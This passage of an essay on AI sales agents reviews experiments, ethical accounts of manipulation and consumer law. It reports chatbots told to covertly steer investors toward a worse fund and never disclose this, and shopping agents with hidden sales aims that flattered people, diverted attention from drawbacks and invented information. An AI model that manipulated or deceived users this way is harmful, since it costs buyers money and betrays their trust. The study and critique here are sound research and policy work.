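None of those tests involved a human buyer. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) examined whether people follow such advice, using a choice with an indisputable right answer.

In the experiment, 2,300 people played investors. Each received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, and 400 units were worth £1 in real pay. Participants first decided how much of each 100 to put into an index fund, which tracks a whole market. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units on each payment and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units on each payment and 3% of the final value.

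The table shows what remains of one payment after both fees, before any market growth.

| Payment | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.13 | (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.83 |
| 100 | (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 | (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 |

Someone who invests 45 should choose fund A, and someone who invests 100 should choose fund B. The two funds are equally good at a payment of about 66.7. Market growth multiplies both results by the same number, so the same fund is better whether the market rises or falls and however cautious the investor is. For any whole-number payment, one of the funds is therefore a dominated option. A computer could identify the worse fund from the fees and the payment alone.

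Participants had to fix the amount before they saw the exact fees, so the advice could affect only their choice of fund.

Some of them then talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its instructions were to favour either fund A or fund B, chosen at random, to "subtly steer" people who asked for a recommendation or seemed undecided, and never to reveal this. They included no arguments for either fund. In a separate check, Greubel and colleagues asked the same model 1,000 times simply to identify the better fund for a randomly drawn amount, and it was right 99% of the time. So it recommended the worse fund because of the instruction rather than a lack of skill.

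Other investors got the same chatbot, presented as their bank's adviser. A participant playing the bank earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund, and investors knew the bank could profit from their choice. A third group of investors chatted with a human adviser who could earn the same £2.50. Most of these advisers were ordinary participants, but in 200 pairs the adviser was someone who said they worked as a financial adviser.

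Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The next table gives the share who did so with each kind of adviser.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral-looking chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional human adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

When the neutral-looking chatbot steered people toward the better choice, it corrected an estimated two thirds of the mistakes they would have made on their own. When it steered them toward a worse one, it misled nearly half of those who would have chosen well. Both estimates assume that it influenced people only in the intended direction.

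The chatbot did this with very little conversation. Investors could send up to ten messages but most often sent just one, and the chatbot had instructions to answer in no more than three short sentences. People who received the bad advice were only a little less satisfied than those who received the good advice, which suggests they weren't very suspicious. With the neutral-looking chatbot, the bad advice was rated 3.75 out of 5 and the good advice 4.08.

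Telling investors that the bank could profit from their choice made no detectable difference. But they didn't learn which fund it earned money on or how much it would earn, so they had a reason to be cautious without knowing which fund to be cautious about. A warning such as "Your bank earns £2.50 if you choose fund A" would be much more useful, but the experiment didn't test one.

The stakes were also tiny. At the index's average growth of 18% per period, choosing the wrong fund would have cost someone investing 45 per period about 4 pence in total, and someone investing 100 about 6 pence. Hardly anyone would do careful arithmetic for that. But the loss was between 2% and 3.5% of the investment in these two cases, which would be worth checking in a real pension. Greubel and colleagues point out that many real fees recur every year and add up to large sums over thirty years. People choosing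 a pension may be more careful than these participants were, but they also have to compare more than two funds and longer lists of fees.

### Whether the chatbot is more persuasive than a person

The bank's chatbot influenced investors more than the lay advisers did. Compared with lay advisers, the chatbot raised the share of investors who chose the better fund by 9.9 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 13.6 points when it promoted the worse one.

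The chatbots' lead over the professionals is much less certain. Greubel and colleagues combined the two chatbot groups for this comparison. The chatbots did 6.4 points better than the professionals at promoting the better fund, which is only weak evidence of a difference at this sample size, and 3.6 points better at promoting the worse fund, which could easily be chance. The professionals were also working under unusual conditions, typing to a stranger about an invented product, while many financial advisers rely on meetings and long relationships with clients.

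The researchers analysed the conversations to find out why the chatbot outdid the human advisers. Investors sent about as many messages to the chatbot as to the human advisers. Both kinds of adviser usually made a clear recommendation, and both talked mostly about fees, the chatbot in 91% of conversations and the humans in 81%. The chatbot's replies were longer and more analytical, while the humans sounded more confident and more positive. None of these differences explained why the chatbot did better.

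GPT-5 mini then rated the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 9, with no label showing who had written the advice. The chatbot's advice averaged 6.22 and the human advice 4.73. Each extra point on this scale was associated with a 6.6-percentage-point higher chance that the investor chose the promoted fund. When the researchers adjusted for this rating, the gap between the chatbot and people in how often investors chose that fund shrank from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2. When they also adjusted for differences in language, the gap was 6.3 percentage points.

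This doesn't explain very much, because a high score indicates that the advice was the kind that persuades, but not what made it so. GPT-5 mini was also rating its own writing, and models may rate their own style more highly. Greubel and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the ratings with another company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so self-preference probably doesn't fully explain the scores. Investors also knew whether their adviser was an AI, and some may have trusted software more with a question about fees. Researchers could separate the effect of this knowledge from that of the writing by showing people identical advice and varying only who had supposedly written it.

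The claim that AI is more persuasive than people is even weaker outside this experiment. A 2025 meta-analysis of experiments comparing language models with human persuaders did not find enough evidence to conclude that they differed overall. Which is more persuasive probably depends on the model, the subject and, above all, the human persuaders, since a survey participant offered a £2.50 bonus is less persuasive than a good salesperson.

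It may not matter much to a buyer whether a chatbot or a human adviser is more persuasive. A bank can't provide a trained adviser for every customer with a small question late at night, but it can provide a chatbot for very little money. Even if the chatbot were only as persuasive as an ordinary adviser on commission, far more people would hear the sales pitch.

### One good product and three bad ones

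Shoppers seldom choose between two products that differ only in their fees. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied choices closer to ordinary shopping, but they had to decide for themselves which products were harmful.

Of the 233 participants, 116 considered three purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. For each purchase, they read about an imaginary buyer's needs and budget, then rated four unnamed options. One option met the needs within the budget. Another resembled a scam, as it had an attractive price and few or no reviews, and could only be pre-ordered. A third had unnecessary features and exceeded the budget, and the fourth looked cheap at first but needed a subscription.

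Participants then talked with an agent based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The agent was neutral, had a hidden aim of selling one of the harmful options, or had that aim plus a list of psychological tactics such as flattery, guilt and false urgency. The table shows how participants' preferred option changed.

| After the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim with tactics |
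|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Stayed with the good option | 16.7% | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Stayed with a harmful option | 23.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| Moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

These figures come from the paper's results section and supplement. For the last row, the abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the hidden aim, but those numbers would make the columns add up to more than 100%.

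Giving an agent a hidden aim more than doubled the share of decisions that moved to a harmful option. Some of these moves were from one harmful option to another, so not all of them meant giving up a good choice. People's final preferences are easier to interpret. They preferred a harmful option in about 52% of cases after talking with the neutral agent and about 85% after talking with either of the other agents.

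The 52% figure means either that many people choose badly even with honest help or that they disagreed with the researchers about what was good for the imaginary buyer. For example, someone might sensibly prefer a low initial price and plan to cancel the subscription. The absolute rates are therefore hard to interpret, but the agents can still be compared because everyone saw the same options.

Adding the psychological tactics did not significantly raise the share of harmful choices. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm, even if a company has no expertise in manipulation. They may be right, but even the agent without the list of tactics was given the participant's personality scores, told to consider the weaknesses that went with them, and told it would earn 100 points for selling the target product. Each of these groups also had only 38 people, so the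 experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points in either direction.

The agent with the list mostly used the gentler tactics on it. In about 30% of its replies it tried to make the product feel pleasant to own, and in 23% it diverted attention from a drawback. In another 16% it presented a disadvantage as a benefit, for instance by calling a higher price "an investment in yourself", much as the T-shirt assistant did. It invented time pressure in only 3% and made up information in 4%.

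Most people still found these agents helpful, 87% when the agent had only the hidden aim and 79% when it also had the tactics. Unprompted, 13% of the first group and 29% of the second mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the tactics made the agent's motive easier to notice without making the agent more effective.

All of the purchases were hypothetical, and participants were given an imaginary buyer's needs instead of using their own. Someone who has spent a month looking for a fitness tracker may hold to her preference more firmly than someone who has just read about an imaginary buyer.

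### Who is easier to steer

Greubel and colleagues found some signs that financial knowledge protects people. They asked investors four standard questions, such as whether a share that falls by 40% and then rises by 40% has lost money. When an adviser promoted the worse fund, each additional correct answer was associated with a roughly 5 percentage point higher chance of choosing the better fund anyway. Each additional ten years of age was associated with a 5 or 6 percentage point lower chance. But half of the investors were under 30, so the age result is weak evidence about pensioners, who are usually assumed to be at risk. Age and knowledge were also just two of many background measures, and the experiment was not designed to test their effects.

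Even investors who did well on their own were easy to mislead. Fund B was better for those who invested at least 67 units, and without advice, 87.7% of them chose it. When the neutral-looking chatbot promoted fund A, only 48.4% chose fund B. Greubel and colleagues therefore doubt that financial literacy alone is enough protection.

A simple shortcut may explain part of the 87.7%. Fund B has the lower percentage fee, and many people have learned to compare funds by that number, which gives the right answer for large payments and the wrong one for small payments. Among people who invested 66 units or less, just 28.1% chose the better fund without advice, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the successful investors therefore probably used the same shortcut, which happened to be right for them, and had no calculation of their own to check the chatbot's advice against. The people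 who invested less also gained most from honest advice. Of these, 74.4% chose correctly when the neutral-looking chatbot promoted the better fund, and 85.6% did when the bank's chatbot promoted it.

In the shopping experiment, people with lower self-esteem made worse choices (p = .03). Sabour and colleagues also mention trust in AI and unemployment, but neither link was statistically significant. Age made no detectable difference. The analysis included 27 items about people's background, personality and circumstances, so chance alone would be expected to produce about one result as strong as the one for self-esteem. It also combined all three agents, so it could show who chose badly overall, but not who was especially vulnerable to an agent with a hidden aim.

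How hard an agent pushes may also depend on how wealthy the buyer seems. In the flight tests, Wu and colleagues gave each imaginary traveller a job and life circumstances that suggested wealth or hardship. The models generally recommended the expensive flight more often to people who seemed well off. But when a customer had already chosen another flight, two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 Next, did the reverse if they reasoned before responding. They brought up the expensive flight with more than half of the customers who seemed poor and with 31% of those who seemed rich.

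## When persuasion by an agent is wrong

A buyer can lose money after honest advice or gain from dishonest advice, so the financial result can't show whether an agent treated him wrongly. Philosophers and lawyers mostly discuss that question in terms of manipulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, separates three questions that are easy to confuse: what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it may still be justified.

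### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, treat manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). On this account, a buyer needn't understand the psychology of an advertisement, but he must be able to rely on ordinary assumptions about who is trying to influence him and roughly why. He can then take their aims into account when he decides whether to buy.

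But some familiar kinds of manipulation are quite open. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone hides nothing, and most people notice a guilt trip while it is happening. Defenders of the account can answer that these are cases of pressure or of bad reasons rather than manipulation.

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. The word "sufficiently" matters because without it, a friend who recommends a film in a cheerful voice would be a manipulator. On this definition, manipulation comes in degrees and need not be hidden. But the definition is vague, so a shop that wants to behave well can't use it to work out how much reflection is enough.

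The philosopher Robert Noggle argues in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that manipulating people means trying to lead them astray. He describes three "levers": belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, people's beliefs are true and they attend to the relevant ones, their desires match what they think they have reason to do, and their emotions fit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone away from these ideals as the manipulator sees them. Someone who sincerely tries to move a person toward them isn't manipulating, even if he is wrong about them, just as someone who sincerely says something false isn't lying. So the same method can be innocent or manipulative, depending on the aim. On this view, it isn't manipulation to describe hungry children vividly so that a listener feels as much sympathy as the speaker thinks their suffering deserves.

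### Four cases

The invented shops from earlier supply cases on which to try out the accounts:

- **A labelled story.** The shoe shop's agent tells Marta's story under a clear "Sponsored" label. Marta is a real customer and the story is true.
- **An undisclosed sponsor.** Nell compares the two vacuum cleaners fairly and recommends the Corvane, but doesn't mention the fee.
- **An invented past.** Nell says that its own dog sheds too.
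- **One-sided caveats.** The shop has disclosed the fee. Nell warns, truthfully, that the Pellow is noisy and has a small bin, and leaves out how heavy the Corvane is.

Noggle and Sunstein wrote before chatbots sold vacuum cleaners, so the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions.

| Case | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Leading astray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled story | No, if the buyer sees the label | Mildly | Only if the shop thinks the story misleads |
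| Undisclosed sponsor | Yes | To some degree | Yes, if the shop thinks the fee is relevant |
| Invented past | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided caveats | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, unless the shop thinks the weight is irrelevant |

The accounts differ most clearly on Marta's story. Sunstein discusses a similar case, a scene from a television drama in which an advertising man sells a Kodak slide projector as a time machine that takes people back to childhood. He considers the pitch modest and fairly harmless manipulation. A label wouldn't change that verdict, because he thinks openness is usually necessary but never enough. People would still have grounds to object, for example, to a cinema that announced subliminal advertisements in its previews. Noggle's judgment would depend on the shop's own opinion of the story. If its returns show that most buyers' feet still hurt, and it tells the story anyway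 to make the next buyer expect relief, it is leading her astray, even though the story is true of one baker.

In the case of the undisclosed fee, the man knows that the shop wants to sell him something, but he may reasonably assume that it doesn't mind which machine he picks. The fee makes that assumption false. In a similar example from Noggle, a charity collects for a good cause without mentioning that much of the money pays for salaries. But a shop that sincerely thought its fee was irrelevant would not meet Noggle's definition. That seems too generous to the shop, since it is easy to believe that one's own income is irrelevant.

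Under all three accounts, the invented dog is wrong because it is a lie. A man who remembers that he is talking to software may take the remark as a figure of speech. It then hardly deceives him, but it may still suggest experience with dog hair that nobody had.

The caveats are a harder test because the man knows about the fee. He can expect Nell to favour the Corvane, so the influence is no longer plainly hidden, but he still can't tell which warning is missing. Sunstein notes that a seller can manipulate by drawing attention to a real feature and making it seem far more important than it is. Noggle counts deliberate omissions and true but irrelevant facts as ways of leading people astray. These accounts fit the case better, since disclosing a motive doesn't supply the facts that someone left out because of it.

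Noggle admits that his test is hard to apply because people can seldom be sure what a stranger intends. He would rather encourage people to examine their own motives than set up a system of blame. A company's software is easier to examine than a stranger's intentions. Investigators can read the agent's instructions and repeat the conversation with a different sponsor. If the agent then warns against the Corvane instead of the Pellow, its warnings never expressed anyone's honest opinion of the two machines.

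Another problem is that all three accounts require someone who intends the influence. When the aim to sell comes from training or from a search ranked by profit, perhaps nobody meant this buyer to overlook anything. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a group based largely at Google DeepMind, defines manipulation by an AI system without mentioning intention. Under its definition, an output is manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. That definition suits a trained agent better, although it leaves open whom to blame.

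### Whether a contented buyer has a complaint

Suppose that Nell never mentions the fee, and the man buys the Corvane and is happy with it for ten years. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, which comes from the result of persuasion, from process harm, which comes from how it was done. Manipulation causes process harm even if the result is good, as it is for the man. Giving someone good reasons honestly causes no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. For example, someone might follow sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to something in it.

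Susser and colleagues regard damage to autonomy, a person's capacity to make choices for their own reasons, as a deeper harm than lost money. On this view, a shop can wrong a customer who is happy with his purchase. Sunstein gives the example of a buyer who is manipulated into getting a car and ends up enjoying it very much. He thinks the manipulation may have been justified, but that it was still manipulation.

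Many people would happily let someone else choose their vacuum cleaner, so this may not matter much here. But people who hand over a decision normally assume that the adviser is on their side, and this buyer's assumption was wrong. He may be content only because he doesn't know that. Sunstein suggests that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often a sign of manipulation.

Many buyers may not feel betrayed. In the e-book experiment, most people who had kept a book after the unlabelled sales pitch still kept it when they learned they had been steered. But buyers' feelings can't show whether the persuasion was wrong, because people can shrug off a real wrong or resent a harmless remark. So Sunstein asks whether the influence engaged a person's judgement, whatever that person believes about it.

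El-Sayed and colleagues describe manipulation as a wrong that other considerations can sometimes outweigh. Sunstein is more willing to accept it, on welfare grounds, when the manipulator is both well informed and benign. He is generally suspicious of manipulators because he thinks people usually know their own interests best, and anyone who had those interests at heart could explain instead of manipulating them. An agent that has asked about a man's flat, dog and budget may be well informed, but it isn't benign if the fee determines how it uses his answers.

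### Four defences

Shops can point out that salespeople and advertisers have always done this, but advertisers are excused because people know their role. Sunstein gives the shops' argument some support when he says that in advertising campaigns, whose purpose everyone knows, "manipulation is the coin of the realm". A customer in a car showroom also has a good idea who pays the salesman, but a person who asks a chat assistant to compare two machines may think he is using a reference tool.

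The comparison might equally count against the advertisers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have argued for decades over whether ordinary advertising manipulates people. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire", while Robert Arrington argued that it very seldom manipulates anyone. Michael Phillips conceded that some advertising is manipulative but collected evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power. His defence is hard to apply to a chatbot as persuasive as the one in the e-book experiment.

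Another defence, that buyers remain free, rules out coercion but not manipulation. The man could have said no, closed the window or looked up the Pellow elsewhere, so nobody coerced him. Manipulation leaves people's options alone and, in the words of the philosopher Joseph Raz, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The ease of leaving does affect how bad the manipulation is, and Sunstein expects a well-functioning competitive market to limit what manipulators can gain. But competition can limit those gains only when buyers discover the manipulation, and the contented man does not.

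Defenders also say that no presentation is neutral. Nell has to name one machine first and leave out most of the forty, much as a surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate, its death rate or both in some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He uses the crush to shove a rival candidate out of the door, but the crowding didn't make that shove inevitable. Similarly, Nell may put a light machine first because the customer has stairs, but having to put something first doesn't justify choosing the Corvane for its fee.

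The strongest defence of persuasion by agents is that they help people choose well. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that people seek persuasion when they want to learn a skill or manage their weight. A patient agent can explain suction to somebody who would be embarrassed to ask in a shop, and sponsors may pay for a service that buyers get free. In the fund experiment, the kind of chatbot that talked investors into a dominated fund also corrected many of their mistakes when it was instructed to favour the better fund.

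These benefits can justify having an agent, and perhaps having sponsors too, but they don't justify hiding the sponsor. If the shop needs the sponsor's fee to run Nell, it can tell the man so. It may lose some sales, but only those it could make because he didn't know about the sponsor.

### What is different about an AI agent

An instruction in a system prompt affects every conversation at once, and nobody reads most of them. A dishonest salesman can mislead only the customers he has time for, and a colleague may overhear him. El-Sayed and colleagues give this lack of human review as one reason to treat AI persuasion as a new kind of risk. Scale also removes variety, because a thousand conversations with Nell all carry the same slant. In a shop, a customer can ask a second salesman about the Corvane, and he may disagree with the first. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation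 with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein names AI among the technologies that give companies a particular capacity to manipulate people out of their time and money.

El-Sayed and colleagues find little process harm in tailoring persuasion to a person, since good advice has to fit the person who gets it. Nell, for example, should talk about dog hair to a man with a dog. But tailoring also makes manipulative tactics work better, as when an agent frightens someone who is prone to anxiety. An agent can also change its approach after each reply and, over a long relationship, persuade a person in steps too small to notice.

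The appearance of impartiality also matters because people tell an adviser things that they would keep from a seller. The man gave Nell his $200 limit in his first message, which few people would do with a car dealer. A shop may ask about a budget and recommend a machine that costs $189, but it shouldn't learn the budget by appearing to be the buyer's helper and then use it to make a sale.

People accept intermediaries who work for both sides, provided they know about it. Noggle argues that an implicit agreement not to manipulate is part of any relationship based on mutual trust and a wish to promote the other person's interests. A shop doesn't have to offer customers such a relationship. But if it writes Nell's lines so that Nell sounds like a knowledgeable friend, it is asking for that trust without accepting the agreement not to manipulate. An agent that began by saying "I work for the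 shop, which earns more on some of these" would be asking for much less trust.

### Vulnerable buyers and attached users

El-Sayed and colleagues say that how easily people are persuaded can depend on their age, mental health, personality and knowledge of the subject, and on when a message arrives. They also single out financial settings, and the use of AI as an assistant or companion, as sensitive.

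Noggle gives an example that a selling agent could easily copy. Jill fears that her employer will lay people off. Her partner Jack reminds her of the lay-offs while they are discussing whose family to visit over the holidays, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. Everything he says may be true. Suppose that Jill mentions the lay-offs to a shop's agent while she is looking for a mattress, and the agent brings them up again just before it asks her to order. Her fear has no bearing on which mattress is best, and the agent would be using it to wear her down.

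Sunstein allows that parents manipulate small children, and carers manipulate people with dementia, partly for the child's or patient's own good. That justification doesn't apply to a selling agent when the benefit goes to a sponsor. The agent also often can't tell who is vulnerable, so a deployer that permits pressure tactics has to expect them to reach people unable to resist them.

Attachment to an agent raises a problem that disclosure doesn't solve. A man might talk every night with a character in a companion app. She tells him she would love to see him in a certain jacket, and a label shows that the jacket's maker paid for the remark. He knows that she is software and that the remark is an advertisement, so the hidden-influence account gives him little reason to object.

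Noggle thinks that people can't be real friends unless they renounce manipulation, and Sunstein says that someone who uses psychological techniques to steer her friends is treating them as instruments. El-Sayed and colleagues add that AI systems have no emotions or bonds, so an AI system that builds rapport always risks deceiving people into thinking it has them.

The man might answer that he enjoys pleasing her and that the jacket is a fair price for the pleasure, much as people pay for extras in a game. If he would still say so after thinking it over, it is hard to insist he is mistaken. It would be different if she turned cold whenever he declined. Some philosophers count pressure as a form of manipulation in its own right because it penalizes refusal, and for a lonely person, losing her warmth could be far worse than paying for the jacket.

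### Who is responsible

Three companies may be involved in a single recommendation, and each can do something about it that the others can't. The deployer is closest to the buyer: it writes the persona, knows about the fee and sees the complaints and returns. If it tells the agent to hide the fee, it is clearly to blame. If the slant comes from training or from the catalogue search, lack of intent is a poor excuse when the deployer could have run a few hundred test conversations to check for bias but didn't.

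The developer of the language model can find out whether its model will promote a worse product when told to, and can set limits for every shop that uses the model, even if it has never heard of the Corvane. The sponsor may never see a conversation, but if it pays for each sale without asking how the agent makes them, it rewards any method that sells. Each company is morally responsible for its own part, so blaming one doesn't reduce the responsibility of the others. Legal liability follows separate rules.

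Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, presented a case to 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents. In it, a company tells a sales agent to make as many sales as possible each quarter. The agent exaggerates, presses people to decide quickly, follows up often and disparages competitors. None of this is illegal, but complaints rise sharply and customers leave. The participant then learns that these tactics closely resemble those of some of the more effective human sellers. A colleague argues that each company using the agent should choose its own tactics as long as they are legal, and suggests a dial to set how aggressive the agent is. The interviewers asked where the limits should lie and whether to hold the agent to a higher standard than a person.

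Roberts and Zarrin found that participants reasoned in three ways across this case and two others, about scheduling and procurement. Some appealed to legality, business interests and the customer's right to decide. A software engineer in this group thought that a tool bears no responsibility for its use, and asked whether OneNote, a note-taking program, would be at fault if he used it to plan a robbery. Others looked to technical safeguards and human review. A third group, including a product manager who said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," argued from moral duties that go beyond the law.

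The study is small, and Roberts and Zarrin acknowledge that their sorting of the answers was partly subjective. They cite one engineering manager as an example of design-centred reasoning but later describe the same person as consistently customer-focused. Most of the published quotations also don't show which case the speaker had in mind, so we can't tell from the interviews how many of the 11 would have restrained the sales agent.

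The comparison with OneNote is weak because a note-taking program doesn't choose words that frighten a buyer into ordering. The dial weakens it further, because a developer that builds a setting for more pressure has foreseen the pressure and can hardly call its product neutral. The "customer" in these arguments is the company that bought the agent, and respecting its freedom to choose sales tactics doesn't protect the freedom of the person the agent is selling to.

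Roberts and Zarrin do tie one answer to the sales case, from a product manager who usually argued from business interests. On the dial and the higher standard, this participant made an openly ethical argument, but only because it agreed with the long-term interests of the company and its customers. Ethics and those interests did agree in the invented case, since angry buyers were leaving. But the unlabelled persuasion in the e-book experiment left people's ratings unchanged, so a company that waited for complaints would have had no reason to stop.

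## What consumer law already forbids

A judge can decide whether a shop broke the law without defining manipulation. Consumer law has narrower tests, such as whether the seller misled an ordinary buyer about something important, hid a payment or applied improper pressure. Most of these tests predate chatbots and apply to them unchanged.

Three invented examples make the tests easier to compare. A shoe shop's agent tells the woman with aching feet, "I have worn these for years." Nell recommends the Corvane and doesn't mention the fee. A clothes shop's agent says that a more expensive shirt "might last longer", which is true.

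### Misleading an ordinary buyer

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this ban. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about the product. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a particular buyer was misled. It also expects sellers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

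The European Union's main law on the subject is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state has written into its national law. Under the directive, a statement is misleading if it is false, or if its overall presentation deceives people even though the facts are correct. Leaving out information that a buyer needs can also be misleading. In both cases, the practice must be likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The United Kingdom kept much the same tests after leaving the EU, and since April 2025 they have been in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

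The law's average consumer is a hypothetical person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A judge works out how this person would typically react. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that this isn't a statistical test, so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of buyers were misled. But the Commission also advises authorities to use behavioural evidence, and in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. An experiment like the one with e-books could therefore help show how ordinary people react to a sales pitch.

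The court also reads "decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo*, a 2013 case about a supermarket promotion, it held that deciding to enter the shop counts. By the same reasoning, the man with the dog may have taken a relevant decision when he trusted Nell's comparison and didn't look elsewhere. A claimant might then succeed without showing that he would have bought the Pellow.

### Payment behind a recommendation

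Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, people who gain from recommending a product must disclose their connection with the seller if buyers wouldn't expect it and it could change how much weight buyers give the recommendation. The guides are the FTC's interpretation of section 5, not a separate law, so the agency still has to prove deception in each case.

A 2015 FTC policy statement treats even a truthful advertisement as deceptive if its format leads reasonable people to think it is independent or impartial. The FTC had news articles, search results and social media in mind, but a sponsored recommendation inside an apparently neutral AI answer seems to fit the description well.

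In 2024 the FTC adopted a stricter rule that forbids businesses to create reviews or testimonials by people who don't exist or who never used the product. If the shoe shop's agent makes up Marta the baker and presents her as a real customer, the shop is probably breaking this rule, even if the shoes are good.

The EU directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to show that they affected a buyer. Traders may not falsely pose as consumers or submit false consumer reviews. They must also clearly disclose when someone has paid for an advertisement or a higher ranking in search results. When the EU added the search rule in 2019, it explained that the payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission on each sale. The Corvane's fee fits that description if it is the reason Nell puts the Corvane first. It is less certain that two vacuum cleaners in a chat reply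 count as "search results", but the man did ask a question and receive a selection of products.

The UK's 2024 Act has its own list of banned practices, including fake reviews. In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, published guidance called *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. One of its examples is an agent that asks customers what they want and finds them the cheapest matching deals. Under the guidance, the business should clearly disclose how much of the market the agent has searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. A comparison service that hid a supplier's commission would go against this advice. The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but businesses must still meet the legal duties behind it.

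### Pressure and vulnerable buyers

An agent can also break the law without misleading anyone. The EU directive forbids aggressive practices, in which harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs a buyer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means using a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without a threat of force. Courts also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the buyer's judgement.

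That comes close to the mattress shop whose agent reminds Jill of the lay-offs at work just before it asks her to order. A court would still have to decide whether fear of losing a job is grave enough, and whether the shop "knew" about her fear when only its software had read her message. If the shop had told the agent to use customers' worries, the second question would be easy to answer.

The directive gives extra protection to groups that are particularly vulnerable because of their age, infirmity or credulity, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. The court then asks how an average member of that group would react. This test works for an advertisement aimed at pensioners, but it is less suited to a selling agent, which may find out mid-conversation that one customer is grieving or in debt. UK law handles such cases a little better, because the 2024 Act also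 recognises that people's circumstances can make them vulnerable.

In the US, the FTC can treat pressure as an unfair practice if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. According to the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury, so an agent that costs a million shoppers a dollar each could meet the first condition. The company would probably argue that shoppers could have avoided the loss by checking another shop, but that argument is weaker if the agent hid information that would have given them a reason to check.

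Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act adds little protection in a sales conversation with an AI agent. It forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it covers only services that publish material from their users, such as marketplaces and social networks, and not a shop that sells only its own stock through its own chat window. Even on a marketplace, it doesn't apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers, and the directive covers almost everything a trader does to sell to consumers.

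### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act does have a ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. For a selling agent to break it, the following must all be true:

- A company places the agent on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The agent uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or have that aim, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
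- The resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The EU's ban on manipulative AI doesn't require anyone to have intended the harm. According to the European Commission, it can apply even to a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without its developer intending it. The ban would therefore cover cases that ethical accounts miss when they depend on someone's intention. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

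Most shopping falls outside the ban because the harm must be significant. Financial harm counts, and the European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that offers fraudulent products and causes large losses. The number of people affected also matters, but the effect on each person must still be significant. The extra euro that shoppers spent on a T-shirt wouldn't qualify, nor would the few pence that investors lost by choosing the wrong fund. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as high and partly subjective.

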